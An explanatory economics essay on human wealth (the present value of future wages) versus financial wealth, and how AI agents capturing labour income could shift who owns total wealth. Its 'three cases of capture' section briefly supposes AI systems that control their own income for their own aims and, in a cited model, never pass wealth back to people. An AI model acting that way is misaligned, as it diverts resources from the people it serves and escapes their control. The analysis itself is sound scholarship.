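# Human wealth and financial wealth when AI agents may capture future labour income

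## Human wealth, financial wealth and the question AI raises

Human wealth is the present value of the wages people can expect to earn over the rest of their working lives. Financial wealth is the market value of claims on everything else that produces income: shares, bonds, land, machines and AI systems. Together they make up total wealth. Household wealth statistics normally cover only financial wealth, because people can't sell their future wages on an exchange. Yet Huggett and Kaplan describe a common view that earning power is by far the most valuable asset most people own.

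AI may change who receives the income that human work now earns. Economists have begun to study AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue tasks and make transactions with little human direction. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) surveys how such systems might deal with people and with each other, and what institutions their markets would need. If agents take over most paid work, human wealth shrinks. Whether people as a group then become poorer or lose control of the economy depends on who owns the agents and whether the agents' income goes to people at all.

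### One household

Suppose a household has $50,000 in savings and expects to earn $50,000 a year in wages for another 40 years. The wages add up to $2 million, but a payment decades away is worth less than the same sum now, because money in hand can earn interest. At a discount rate of 4% a year, the wages are worth about $990,000 today. Total wealth is therefore about $1.04 million, and 95% of it is human wealth.

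Suppose the household now learns that AI will take over its line of work in ten years and that it will find no other work. This year's wage and the bank balance stay the same, but human wealth drops by about $585,000, to about $405,000. The loss is nearly twelve times the household's savings.

Annual income figures would not show this. The labour share, the fraction of one year's income that comes from human work, is about 96% for this household both before and after the news ($50,000 in wages and $2,000 in interest). It would stay near that level for ten years and then collapse.

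Adding wages and savings into one sum is an old idea, and its best-known defence is in Milton Friedman's *The Implications of the Pure Theory of Consumer Behavior* (1957). Friedman considered a consumer who knows that it will receive R1 this year and R2 next year, and who can borrow or lend at interest rate i. The most it can spend this year is R1 + R2/(1 + i), which Friedman calls its wealth. Shifting receipts from one year to the other without altering that sum does not change the best spending plan. So at a given interest rate, spending depends on wealth, and this year's pay matters only as a part of it. Friedman defines income proper, or permanent income, as what a household could consume while keeping its wealth intact. For the household above, that is 4% of $1.04 million, or about $41,600 a year, before the news and about $18,200 after. If the household plans to spend all its wealth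 over the 40 years, it can spend about $52,500 a year before the news and $23,000 after.

Adding human and financial wealth together hides how much harder human wealth is to sell or borrow against. Friedman observes that a society without slavery has no market in human beings like the market for other capital, and that people can borrow much more easily against a physical asset than against future earnings. In *The Demand for Money*, Friedman (1971) adds that people can convert human wealth into other wealth only slowly, by saving out of current pay, and can convert other wealth into human wealth by paying for training. A shareholder who suspects bad news can sell the same day, but the household cannot sell years 11 to 40 of its career to a buyer who is more optimistic about AI. Economists describe markets with such gaps as incomplete. Friedman allowed for this gap by letting the fraction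 of income that people consume depend on how much of their wealth is in non-human form.

Human and financial wealth also differ legally. In *Wealth as Control of the Future*, Manduca (2023) interprets a person's wealth as the extent of their legally enforceable claims on future income. This fits bonds and shares very well but human wealth badly, because few workers hold an enforceable claim to a wage 20 years from now. An employer can therefore eliminate most of a household's wealth without breaking any contract.

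Human wealth also differs from human capital, the skills that help to earn it, though the terms are often confused. Huggett and Kaplan, for instance, use "value of human capital" for the discounted stream of future earnings. *Human Wealth and Human Capital* (Lazear, 1975) shows that more human capital need not mean more human wealth. If all workers have the same abilities and opportunities, graduates earn higher wages over fewer working years, and competition adjusts those wages until they just make up for the pay that graduates gave up while studying. A degree then adds to a person's skills but leaves lifetime wealth unchanged, so schooling is simply a way to save. It creates wealth only where people differ, because those with a talent for academic work earn more than the market return on most of their schooling. Automation can take away most of a person's human wealth while leaving their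 human capital intact. A translator whose clients all switch to AI, for example, knows as many languages as before but has lost most of her future earnings.

### Where the lost wages go

So far, the analysis has let only one household adjust and held the rest of the economy fixed. In a general-equilibrium analysis, wages, interest rates, asset prices and saving adjust together until every market clears.

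The employer who stops paying the household $50,000 a year still has the money, or pays it to whoever supplies the AI. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, builds a growth model around this point. When AI automates a job, the wage passes to whoever controls the system that now does the work. "Capture" means this shift of income from human work to the owners of AI systems, or to the systems themselves. Maresca assumes that capture is complete, with AI replacing human labour one for one, the total quantity of labour staying fixed, and any gain in productivity entering separately as faster growth. In real markets, if AI suppliers compete hard, part of the old wage reaches customers as lower prices. Either way, much of the household's $585,000 goes to somebody else, so counting only the losses would badly overstate how much poorer society had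 become.

Interest rates also affect the value of human wealth. If higher rates meant the household had to discount at 6% instead of 4%, its 40 years of wages would be worth about $750,000, even if nobody lost a job. In Maresca's simulations, the expectation of capture alone raises interest rates before any automation happens, because households compete to save.

*AI and GE*, a worked answer to a doctoral exam question in microeconomics, uses a simple general-equilibrium model to argue that people end up better off. It supposes that someone patents an AI that substitutes perfectly for human labour and costs nothing to copy. While the patent lasts, the holder restricts supply to keep the price above cost, so human wages fall but not to zero. Output per person still rises, because the AIs add to production and only humans consume. The conclusion follows from the premises, but it depends heavily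 on the premise that only humans consume.

### Two shares that are easy to confuse

In public debate, people often confuse two fractions that describe what AI might do to wealth. H is human wealth and F is financial wealth, which consists of the part people own and the part AI systems own.

- Labour-claim share = H / (H + F)
- People's share of wealth = (H + financial wealth that people own) / (H + F)

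The labour-claim share is the fraction of all wealth that consists of claims on human work. The people's share is the fraction that human beings own, directly or through a pension fund, a company or a government, whatever the source of the income. Wealth is AI-owned if an AI system controls the income from it and spends that income on the system's own aims, whether or not the system is the legal owner. An agent that trades shares for a pension fund owns nothing in this sense, however freely it trades, because the pensioners get the proceeds.

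If machines do all the work and people own all the machines, H is zero, so the labour-claim share is also zero. The people's share is still 100%, as it was before there were any machines.

At the opposite extreme, the labour-claim share is 100% in the market model of *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020), even though some people in it hold large financial fortunes. Each person's total wealth is human wealth plus a portfolio of Arrow securities, which are contracts that pay out if a specified event occurs. One person's winnings on such a contract are another's losses, so trading redistributes wealth without creating any. A later comment on the model, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Nonergodicity, and Wealth Inequality* (2026), states that average wealth therefore equals human wealth at every date, whatever people believe and however rich some of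 them get. In a real economy, machines and land pull the share below 100%, because the owner's gain is not another person's debt.

As long as people are not net debtors to AI systems, the people's share is at least as large as the labour-claim share, because it includes all of human wealth, H, plus any other wealth people own. People cannot sell their earning power outright, so they will own most wealth as long as that earning power makes up most of it. Once it has gone, their share depends entirely on who owns everything else.

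### Three cases of capture

Suppose an economy starts with total wealth of 100, of which 60 is human and 40 financial, and AI then captures all wages. These figures are illustrative and leave out growth and changes in interest rates.

| | Human wealth | Financial wealth people own | AI-owned wealth | Labour-claim share | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 100% |
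| Most people own some AI | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| A few people own the AI | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| AI controls its own income | 0 | 40 | 60 | 0% | 40% |

The labour-claim share is the same in all three outcomes, so on its own it is a poor guide to whether people should worry. The people's share separates the last row from the other two, but it does not separate broad ownership from narrow, a difference that would matter enormously to most families.

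In Maresca's model, a parameter, λ, sets how concentrated the ownership of AI labour is. When AI arrives, each household receives AI labour in proportion to its capital raised to the power λ. At λ = 0 every household gets the same amount, as if a government had issued it an AI worker that earns what its human worker used to earn, and its finances do not change. If two households each earned $50,000, and one has $50,000 of capital and the other $500,000, the poorer one receives about $9,100 a year of the $100,000 they used to earn between them at λ = 1, and $990 at λ = 2. Maresca thinks λ may well be significantly greater than one, but this is a judgement, not a measurement. The formula is also a stand-in for however markets and politics would actually distribute AI labour.

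*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) gives one reason to expect a high value. Richer individuals and firms can afford more capable agents, and preliminary studies find that more capable agents get significantly better results in negotiations. Richer individuals and firms would then get a larger share of AI income and better terms on every deal their agents make.

Broad ownership would probably require deliberate policy. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) reviews two proposals from the academic literature: universal basic capital, which gives every citizen an equity stake, and a sovereign wealth fund that collects returns on capital for the public. In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders published a bill for a similar federal fund, financed by a tax on AI companies, that would pay dividends (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). In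 one survey, 69% of respondents favoured making AI companies hand half their stock to a public fund (Stanciuc, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, 2026). OpenAI reportedly discussed giving the US government a much smaller stake of 5% (Abdullahi, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, 2026).

Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, noted that no legal mechanism existed for giving the public such equity. At the valuation in that headline, 5% of OpenAI comes to roughly $125 for each US resident, and half the company to about $1,250, while the household lost $585,000. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since a company that captured the wages of millions would be worth far more than $850 billion, and the public's stake would grow with it. But to replace lost wages, the stake would have to be comparable in size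 to human wealth.

In the third case, humans are no longer the only consumers. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents*, sets out a framework that treats humans and machines symmetrically. In conventional economics, humans consume and supply labour, while machines absorb investment and supply capital services. Korinek describes both as entities that absorb spending to maintain, improve or multiply themselves, and that supply services to production. The work aims partly to show that a "machine-only" economy is feasible. In Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Korinek predicts that "AI-enhanced elites or autonomous machines will dominate the labor market", which covers both narrow human ownership and machines that act for themselves. The distinction makes a large difference to the accounts of wealth, because total wealth in general equilibrium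 equals the present value of all future consumption, and in the third case part of that consumption belongs to machines.

When an AI system spends its own income, the money can return to people, for example if the AI buys electricity from a power station that people own. It does not return if the AI buys only from itself or from other AIs. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (2026) models this with two humans and one AI agent who pass units of wealth around by buying each other's services. The AI gets its highest possible reward, 1,000 per step, from buying its own services, so it never passes on a unit it receives. In one equilibrium, the two humans buy only from each other, even where the AI's service would give a better immediate reward, because a unit of wealth that stays between them can be spent again. This result depends on the rewards chosen for the model and on there being only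 two humans, each of whom can see that money spent on the AI will never come back as a sale. In a market of millions, a buyer who takes the AI's better offer bears almost none of that loss, so it is hard to see what would keep people buying only from each other.

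## How a claim on future wages is valued

The simplest way to calculate human wealth is to value each future wage separately and add up the results. At a yearly discount rate r, a wage w due in t years is worth w/(1 + r)^t today. If w₁ is the wage due in one year, w₂ the wage due in two years and so on, then

H = w₁/(1 + r) + w₂/(1 + r)² + w₃/(1 + r)³ + …

The household's $990,000 is the sum of 40 annual wages of $50,000, each discounted to today at 4% a year. The first wage is worth about $48,100 today and the last about $10,400.

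One can also calculate the value one year at a time. In a year, the household will have $50,000 in pay and 39 more annual wages to come, which will then be worth about $979,000. Discounting the total of $1,029,000 by one year at 4% gives $990,000 again. This method is more useful when wages are uncertain, because it requires only the possible outcomes of a single year.

### Uncertain wages

A single discount rate has to account for both the wait for a wage and the risk that the wage will be lower than expected. Arrow securities, which pay out only if a specified event occurs, make it possible to price each outcome separately.

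Suppose next year will be either an ordinary year or a slump. A contract that pays $1 in an ordinary year costs $0.75 today, and one that pays $1 in a slump costs $0.20. Buying both guarantees $1 and costs $0.95, so the riskless interest rate is about 5.3%. A worker who will earn $50,000 in an ordinary year and $30,000 in a slump then has a claim worth

0.75 × $50,000 + 0.20 × $30,000 = $43,500.

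An investor could buy the same payments for that sum, so no other price could last in a market without barriers. If the chance of a slump is 15%, the expected wage is $47,000. A price of $43,500 then implies a discount rate of about 8%. This is higher than 5.3% because the wage falls in a slump, when money is scarce. Based on probability alone, $1 paid only in a slump would cost about $0.14, but people pay $0.20. A wage that rose in slumps would have a discount rate below 5.3%.

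Bouchaud and Farmer (2020), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi-Non-Ergodicity & Wealth Inequality*, apply the same method to a whole working life. In slightly simplified notation, their rule is

H(s) = w + Σ Q(s′ | s) × x′ × H(s′).

Here s is the state of the world today and s′ is a possible state next period. Q(s′ | s) is today's price of one unit of goods in state s′, and x′ is 1 if the person is alive in that state and 0 if not. Human wealth is therefore today's wage plus the market price of all later wages. (The earlier sum left out today's wage. With weekly pay, the difference is tiny.)

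This rule gives a true market price only if people can trade on every possible state. In the model, a state includes both a public signal, such as an optimistic or pessimistic newspaper column, and which people survive the week. A group of 30 people has more than a billion possible combinations of survivors, and the model has contracts for all of them.

The solution is much simpler than the set-up. The wage is the same in every state, and in equilibrium human wealth is too. In a large population, a claim to one unit next period, payable only if a given person survives, costs β(1 − p). The factor β measures how much people value consumption next period relative to consumption now, and p is the chance of dying in between. The rule becomes H = w + β(1 − p)H, which gives

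H = w / (1 − β(1 − p)).

Bouchaud and Farmer set β at 0.97 a year and life expectancy at 50 years. Human wealth is then 1,032 weeks of income, or just under 20 years. This is because the interest rate of about 3% and the death rate of 2% add up to about 5% a year, and 1 divided by 5% is 20.

People in this model disagree about the public signal, and share prices move as their opinions change because shares pay a dividend only after an optimistic signal. Human wealth stays the same because wages arrive after either signal. When the contract that pays after an optimistic signal rises in price, the contract that pays after the other signal falls by the same amount, so the combined value is unchanged. Human wealth would also change if the wage itself depended on the uncertain event, as it does when the event is the arrival of AI that can do the job.

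### Steady growth and an example economy

If wages grow at a constant rate g forever, the long sum reduces to a short formula. The value of the claim also grows at g, and its owner must earn the discount rate r in total, partly as wages and partly as growth in value. So rH = w + gH, which gives

H = w / (r − g),

where w is the coming year's wage. The formula works only if r is greater than g. Otherwise later wages are worth at least as much today as earlier ones, and the sum has no limit.

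Consider an economy with an income of 100 a year, of which 70 is wages and 30 is capital income after wear and tear. The discount rate is 6% and growth is 2%. Human wealth is 70 / (0.06 − 0.02) = 1,750.

Capital is worth 500 whether or not its owners reinvest. Owners who spend all 30 every year will receive a flat 30 forever, worth 30 / 0.06 = 500. Owners who want their capital to keep up with the economy must reinvest 2% of 500, or 10 a year, which leaves 20 to spend, growing at 2% and worth 20 / 0.04 = 500. Dividing the full 30 by 4% would overvalue capital, because capital income grows only if owners add to their capital. Wages grow without such reinvestment here, because the example treats productivity growth as free.

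Financial wealth is therefore 500 and total wealth is 2,250. As a check, people consume 70 from wages and 20 from capital, and 90 / 0.04 is also 2,250.

Lustig, Van Nieuwerburgh and Verdelhan run the same check on US data in *The Wealth-Consumption Ratio*. They define total wealth as the price of a claim to all future consumption, and estimate a discount rate of 3.51% and growth of 2.31%. Total wealth is then 1 / (0.0351 − 0.0231), or about 83 years of consumption. The example gives 25 years only because its gap between r and g is 4 percentage points instead of 1.2. Any figure for human wealth thus depends heavily on the discount rate, which is an empirical question.

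The labour share in the example economy is 70%, but the labour-claim share is 1,750 / 2,250, or about 78%. The two differ because yearly income includes the 10 that owners must reinvest, and wages are about 78% of the income left to consume.

Half of this wealth of 1,750 comes from wages due more than 18 years from now, and about a fifth comes from wages due more than 40 years from now. People who have not yet started work will earn many of those wages.

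### Living workers and future workers

Economists often use Olivier Blanchard's 1985 model to separate the two groups. Econ-ARK's *The Blanchard (1985) Model of Perpetual Youth* derives it step by step. The model assumes that everyone has the same yearly chance of death, p, at every age. If p is 2%, the average remaining life is 50 years, whether a person is 20 or 90. New people replace those who die, so the population stays constant. Everyone works until death, so p is also the rate at which people leave work.

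A worker will still be earning in t years with probability e^(−pt). Applying that probability to each wage has the same effect as raising the discount rate from r to r + p. The human wealth of people now at work is therefore

H(living) = w / (r + p − g) = 70 / (0.06 + 0.02 − 0.02) ≈ 1,167.

The remaining 583 belongs to future workers. (The formula treats pay as a continuous flow. Yearly pay days would make the first figure slightly smaller.)

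Financial wealth needs no such adjustment, because a share keeps paying after its owner dies. In Blanchard's model, people leave nothing to heirs. Insurance companies pay savers an extra 2% a year while they live and take their savings when they die, so a saver earns 8% on an asset that yields 6%. *Optimal taxation and the Domar-Musgrave effect* (Beare and Toda, 2025) uses a yearly version in which insurers divide each survivor's savings by the survival probability. At 98% survival, $100 becomes about $102.04 before interest. Newcomers start with only their future wages.

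| | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Human wealth of living workers | 70 / (6% + 2% − 2%) | 1,167 |
| Human wealth of future workers | 1,750 − 1,167 | 583 |
| All human wealth | 70 / (6% − 2%) | 1,750 |
| Financial wealth | 20 / (6% − 2%) | 500 |
| Total wealth | 90 / (6% − 2%) | 2,250 |

Living people own 1,667 of the total, which is their own human wealth plus all the financial wealth. With the preferences that Econ-ARK assumes, they spend a fixed fraction of it each year, equal to their rate of time preference plus p. Since they consume 90, the fraction is 5.4% and their rate of time preference must be 3.4%. If one immortal family owned the entire 2,250, it would also consume 90, which is 4% of its wealth, and its rate of time preference would be 4%. People who expect to die spend a larger fraction of their wealth, so they have to be more patient for the interest rate to be the same.

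Full pay until death is unrealistic, so Blanchard also considers workers whose pay falls over their lives. He shows that this adds the rate of decline to the discount rate on wages. If each worker's pay falls by 1% a year relative to the average, living workers hold human wealth of 70 / 0.07 = 1,000 and future workers hold 750. If pay fell faster as skills aged, people who have not started work would hold a larger share of human wealth.

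### Why wages have no market price

In a complete market, a worker could use future wages like any other asset. *Optimal portfolio choice with path dependent benchmarked labor income* (Djehiche, Gozzi and colleagues, 2020) models a worker who can pledge all future wages as collateral, and so can go into debt as long as savings plus the market value of future wages do not fall below zero. That value is well defined because the shocks that move wages in the model also move the prices of traded shares, so the worker can cancel wage risk by trading. If wages grow at a steady average rate, the value is again the wage divided by the difference between the discount rate and the growth rate. The discount rate is now the sum of the riskless rate, the death rate and a premium for risk.

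People in the Bouchaud-Farmer model bet almost all their future pay on a public signal, and most of them lose. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Nonergodicity, and Wealth Inequality* recalculates the results for a simulated population of a million and finds that median total wealth is about 0.5% of average wealth. Since average wealth in this model equals human wealth, the typical person has financial debts worth more than 99% of all their future pay.

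Real workers cannot sell their future wages. The law does not let people sell themselves, so a buyer could not take possession of a worker's career if the worker resigned. A lender faces a similar problem, because borrowers can default and bankruptcy law may then release them from the debt.

The sale would also weaken the worker's reason to earn. Someone who has sold half of their future pay keeps only half of every extra dollar, and someone who has sold all of it has no financial reason to work. Even a buyer with no worries about AI would therefore offer the household less than $990,000 for its wages. Contracts that cover only a small part of future income reduce this problem but don't remove it.

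Future workers cannot trade at all. Someone who will enter the labour market in 2050 cannot buy AI shares today as protection against a lower wage. Farmer (2014) calls this the "absence of prenatal financial markets". People who start work in a recession are worse off for the rest of their lives than those who start in a boom, and Farmer argues that everyone would insure against this before birth if they could. In *The Inefficient Markets Hypothesis*, Farmer, Nourry and Venditti (2012) show that even in a model without trading costs or other frictions, births, deaths and differences in patience are enough to stop competitive financial markets from sharing risk efficiently. So better contracts for today's workers would still leave future workers, who own the 583, uninsured.

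Living people can, however, pass costs on to future workers. Econ-ARK considers a government that gives the public bonds and pays the interest with a permanent tax on everyone, including people not yet born. At the example economy's rates, bonds worth 100 require 6 a year in tax. Living people discount that tax at 8%, because death will end their payments, so its present value to them is 75. They therefore gain 25 at the expense of future workers.

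### What the wages are worth to an uninsured worker

The 1,167 is what living workers' wages would fetch if investors could buy them as easily as shares. The workers may value them at much less. Huggett and Kaplan (2016), in *How large is the stock component of human capital?*, define this private value using the price for a small share of future earnings at which a worker would choose neither to sell nor to buy more.

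Their simplest example follows a worker who has no savings and spends each year's pay. Expected pay is the same every year for 46 years, but each year a random shock permanently raises or lowers it. The riskless interest rate is 1%. Discounting expected pay after the first year at that rate gives a value of about 36 years' earnings. The worker's private discount rate is higher, at approximately

r + ρσ²,

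where ρ measures dislike of risk and σ is the typical size of the yearly shock. With ρ = 2, shocks of 10% reduce the private value to about 24 years' earnings, and shocks of 20% reduce it to about 10. Average pay is identical in all three cases. The value falls because a claim on wages pays least when the worker is poorest and needs the money most.

In the example economy, a worker with ρ = 2 and shocks of 10% would add 2 percentage points to the discount rate. If all living workers were in that position, they would value their wages at 70 / 0.08 = 875, or 292 less than the market value. This probably overstates the gap, because the calculation assumes that workers have no savings. The calculation also applies only to the first small share they sell, because with each sale a worker depends less on one risky wage and so values the rest more highly.

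Nobody has received the 292, and output is no lower because of it. The gap indicates how much workers could gain from insurance. An investor who held small shares in the future wages of thousands of workers would lose little from one worker's bad luck, and could offer a price that both sides preferred to no deal. Huggett and Kaplan see ample room for such arrangements if the legal barriers were removed, although workers' reduced effort would offset part of the gain.

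Huggett and Kaplan estimated earnings risk from the records of American men between 1967 and 1996. They found that future earnings were worth far less to the men themselves than discounting at the riskless rate would imply, mainly because of risk specific to each person. Lasting shocks matter most early in a career, because they affect more years of pay. Limits on borrowing lower the value further. A young graduate who expects good pay but cannot borrow against it will discount even a safe future wage at more than the riskless rate.

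An outside observer can't tell from market prices alone what a person's future wages are worth to them. Huggett and Kaplan (2011), in *Human capital values and returns*, split earnings into a part that a portfolio of traded assets could copy and a remainder that it could not. The first part has a definite price. The value of the remainder depends on the person's attitude to risk, so prices only set limits on it. For US men, those limits meant that the expected yearly return on human wealth could be anywhere between −10% and 17%. When the researchers kept only the risks that all workers share, the range narrowed to between 0.25% and 2.5%.

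A market value for the whole economy's wages deserves more trust than one for a single household's, because most personal good and bad luck cancels out in the total, and share and bond prices contain information about the shared risks that remain. Lustig and colleagues rely on this when they value US wages, and show that their method still works if individuals cannot insure their pay and face limits on borrowing. However, they have to assume that share and bond returns reflect every risk for which investors demand compensation.

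If AI enriches investors when it takes over jobs, the market value of the threatened wages could understate the harm to workers who own no shares in AI companies. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI takes over a worker's $50,000 job next year, and that a certain $1 next year costs $0.95 today. Based on probability alone, a claim that pays $1 only if the takeover happens would cost about $0.095. Investors who own AI companies would already be rich in that event, so they might pay only $0.07 for the claim, which would give the threatened wage a market value of $3,500. A worker with no shares might pay $0.30 for the same claim, which makes the threat to next year's wage equivalent to a loss of $15,000 today. These prices are invented, and investors would value the extra dollar more if a takeover also brought a financial crash.

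## How large human wealth is today

Human wealth made up 78% of total wealth in the example economy because of the numbers chosen for it. For real economies, the main estimates of the labour-claim share range from 64% for the world to over 90% for the United States. They differ mostly in whose work they count and how heavily they discount the future income from it.

### Adding up expected pay

National accountants usually measure human wealth, which they call human capital, with a method that the economists Dale Jorgenson and Barbara Fraumeni developed in the 1980s. *An Accounting Framework for Human Capital* (Mallatt, 2026) applies the method to the United States. The calculation starts with 80-year-olds, whose human wealth Mallatt sets equal to one year's average pay. The human wealth of a 79-year-old is this year's pay plus the human wealth of an 80-year-old, discounted by one year and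 reduced for the chance of dying before 80. Mallatt repeats this step for each younger age down to newborns, separately for each sex and level of education. Below age 35, the calculation also allows for the chance of another year of schooling.

Americans alive in 2023 had human wealth of $355 trillion in 2017 dollars, or about $1.05 million each, assuming a discount rate of 4% and wage growth of 2%. The country's buildings, equipment, software and other produced capital came to $76 trillion, so human wealth was 82% of the two combined, down from 88% in 2000. Produced capital excludes land and whatever investors pay for a company beyond the cost of its assets. Including these would lower the 82%. Mallatt also counts pay after tax, and including the tax, which is the government's claim on human work, would raise it.

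The method assumes that a 25-year-old graduate will earn at 50 what 50-year-old graduates earn now, plus 2% for each year in between. The $355 trillion is therefore the value of American wages if today's pattern of pay continues, with no adjustment for AI.

Mallatt also calculates the cost of producing Americans' skills by adding up past spending on education, including the value of students' and parents' time, and subtracting depreciation. The total is between $26 trillion and $39 trillion, roughly a tenth of the value of the wages. Part of the gap is a return on education, but part must be pay for things that schools don't supply, since people with no schooling would still earn something.

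Because expected wages stay the same, Mallatt's figures also show how much the discount rate matters. Doubling it from 4% to 8% cuts human wealth from $355 trillion to $192 trillion, and its share of the total from 82% to 72%. Produced capital stays at $76 trillion because statisticians value it at replacement cost. In a real market, a higher rate would also lower the prices of shares and land. Even at 20%, human wealth would be $78 trillion, so it is larger than produced capital at almost any discount rate.

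Counting unpaid work changes the estimate even more. *Human Capital Accounting in the United States* (Christian, 2010) includes all time outside work, school and personal care, and values it at each person's after-tax wage. Human wealth is then 16 times the stock of physical assets, or about 94% of the two combined. Mallatt leaves this time out, partly because the method values an hour of a surgeon's free time more highly than an hour of a cleaner's. If AI drove a worker's wage to zero, the method would also value their unpaid hours at nothing, even though they could cook and look after children as well as before.

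Lange, Herrera and Naikal (2021), in *Global and Regional Trends in Wealth, 1995–2018*, put total world wealth at $1,152 trillion in 2018, including natural resources. The World Bank, which published their work, reports that 64% of this was human wealth, or about $102,000 per person. The share was also 64% in high-income OECD countries, where human wealth came to $396,000 per person, but only 34% in other high-income countries, a group that includes the Gulf oil states. In its 2024 edition, which covers 151 countries up to 2020, the World Bank finds that high-income countries held more than two thirds of the world's wealth.

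### Valuing wages from market prices

Lustig and colleagues valued all future US labour income using a discount rate inferred from US bond yields and share returns between 1952 and 2011. Human wealth averaged 92% of total wealth and ranged from 86% to 99%. Total wealth in 2011 was $3.5 million per person in 2005 dollars, of which about $3.2 million was human wealth. The stock market made up 1% of total wealth.

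These sums are large because they include the wages of people not yet born. The same estimate values an average 35-year career at $1 million. Even if every American alive in 2011 had a full career ahead, their wages would account for less than a third of the $3.2 million per person. Without the wages of later generations, human wealth would be at most about 78% of total wealth.

| Estimate | Whose work | Unpaid work | Human wealth as a share of the total |
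|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2023, expected pay | People now alive | No | 82% |
| US, 1994–2006, expected pay | People now alive | Yes | 94% |
| US, 1952–2011, market prices | All generations | No | 92% |
| World, 2018, expected pay | People now alive | No | 64% |

The wages of later generations are irrelevant to a living person's prospects, but total wealth in general equilibrium includes them because they affect how much of all future consumption human work will pay for.

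The estimate from market prices is also very sensitive to the risk premium, the extra return that investors demand for bearing risk. US consumption growth exceeded the short-term interest rate over the period, so without a risk premium the value of all future consumption would be infinite. With a premium of 2.38 percentage points, total wealth equals 83 years of consumption. It would fall to 45 years if the premium were one point higher and rise to 500 years if it were one point lower. The reported standard error is equivalent to a range of about 51 to 135 years.

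### Are wages as risky as shares?

Lustig and colleagues estimate the risk premium on human wealth at 2.31% a year, compared with 6.41% for shares. On this estimate, a claim to all wages is more like a long-term bond than a share. The return on total wealth, which is mostly human wealth, had a correlation of 94% with the return on five-year government bonds and 27% with the return on shares.

During the financial crisis, between 2007 and early 2009, Americans' stock-market wealth per person fell by 65%, while their estimated total wealth rose by 11% because interest rates fell. Between 1979 and 1981, rising interest rates reduced total wealth by $318,000 per person without a comparable crash in shares. A rise in wealth during a deep recession looks suspicious, and Lustig and colleagues concede that they may have understated the losses in the financial crisis, because frightened investors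 rushed into government bonds, which could have pushed yields artificially low.

If future consumption were as risky as shares, total wealth would be only about a quarter as large. If non-human wealth kept its original value, the labour-claim share would then be about 68% instead of 92%. Some earlier work, such as the economist John Campbell's in 1996, similarly assumed that human wealth has the same expected return as financial assets. Lustig and colleagues tested whether they had missed risks that bond and share prices do not reflect. Even when they assumed that investors demand four times as much reward for such risks as for the risk of shares, the premium on total wealth stayed 2.5 percentage points below the premium on shares. But the test relies on data from 1952 to 2011, when no technology took over most human work.

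One person's wages are much riskier than the national total, as the earlier examples showed, but little of that extra risk comes from the stock market. In *The Money Value of a Man*, Huggett and Kaplan divide the value that American men place on their future earnings into parts that behave like different assets. The share-like part is typically less than 35% of the value, and it is smaller than the bond-like part at every age. They also find that the average return on human wealth is higher than the return on shares early in life and declines with age. A high return means that the value is low compared with expected pay, which is consistent with lasting shocks doing more harm early in a career.

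Adding up these private values would understate the nation's human wealth, because Greenwald, Leombroni and colleagues (2021) prove in *Financial and Total Wealth Inequality with Declining Interest Rates* that the sum is lower than the market value when people cannot fully insure their pay. The labour-claim share should use market prices, since financial wealth is also valued that way.

### Who has human wealth

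Human wealth is greatest among the young, who tend to have little other wealth. In Mallatt's figures for 2019, children aged five to nine have an average of $1.6 million. The average peaks at about $2.1 million in the early twenties, when the best-paid years are closer, and falls to $1.7 million by the early thirties. Men in their early twenties have $2.5 million on average and women $1.7 million, partly because women do more of the unpaid work that these figures leave out.

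Greenwald and colleagues modelled US households using income records and wealth surveys. In their model, most people accumulate financial wealth in middle age and spend it in retirement. Human wealth is still the largest part of most households' total wealth until around retirement age. In the model, human wealth includes Social Security, some private pensions and other government transfers as well as wages.

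The next table gives the model's results for 2019, with households ranked separately for each type of wealth. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when every household has the same amount, to 1, when one household has everything.

| | Financial wealth | Human wealth | Total wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 10% | 70% | 31% | 36% |
| Share of the top 1% | 42% | 13% | 18% |
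| Gini coefficient | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

The model matches the measured 71% share of financial wealth held by the top 10% but overstates the measured 35% share held by the top 1%. Total wealth is nearly as evenly distributed as human wealth because human wealth is the larger part, and because households with the most financial wealth tend to be older, with fewer working years left.

Total wealth is therefore distributed much more equally than wealth excluding human wealth. If all human wealth disappeared from the model and nothing else changed, the top 10% would have 70% of total wealth instead of 36%, without becoming any richer. Their share would be the same if AI companies captured the lost income and people owned those companies in proportion to their present financial wealth. Ownership of AI companies could be more concentrated than financial wealth is now, because wealthy households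 keep more of their money in shares and private businesses, while poorer households hold mainly bank deposits, vehicles and homes. However, some of the pensions and transfers that the model counts as human wealth would probably survive, which would make the increase smaller.

### Why this year's labour share is a poor guide

The official US labour share is much lower than any of these American estimates of the labour-claim share. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 52.8% for the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. It was 63.9% at the start of 2000. By the third quarter of 2025 it had already fallen to 53.8%, then a record low (Fortune, 2026), so most of the fall came before AI agents were in wide use. GDN Online attributes the long decline to weaker unions and manufacturing moving abroad,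 and more recently to automation and possibly AI.

FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) defines this figure as the pay of workers in a sector divided by the value of that sector's output. News reports often describe it as labour's share of GDP, but the series covers only businesses outside farming, so it leaves out most government work.

A rough calculation shows how a labour share of 53% is consistent with a labour-claim share near 90%. Of every $100 of output, workers receive $53, and owners must reinvest part of the remaining $47, as in the example economy. Gross investment takes about 20% of US GDP, according to Mallatt. If owners reinvest $20, they have $27 to spend, and workers receive $53 of the $80 that is not reinvested, or 66%. That would be the labour-claim share if investors valued a dollar of yearly wages the same as a dollar of yearly payouts to owners.

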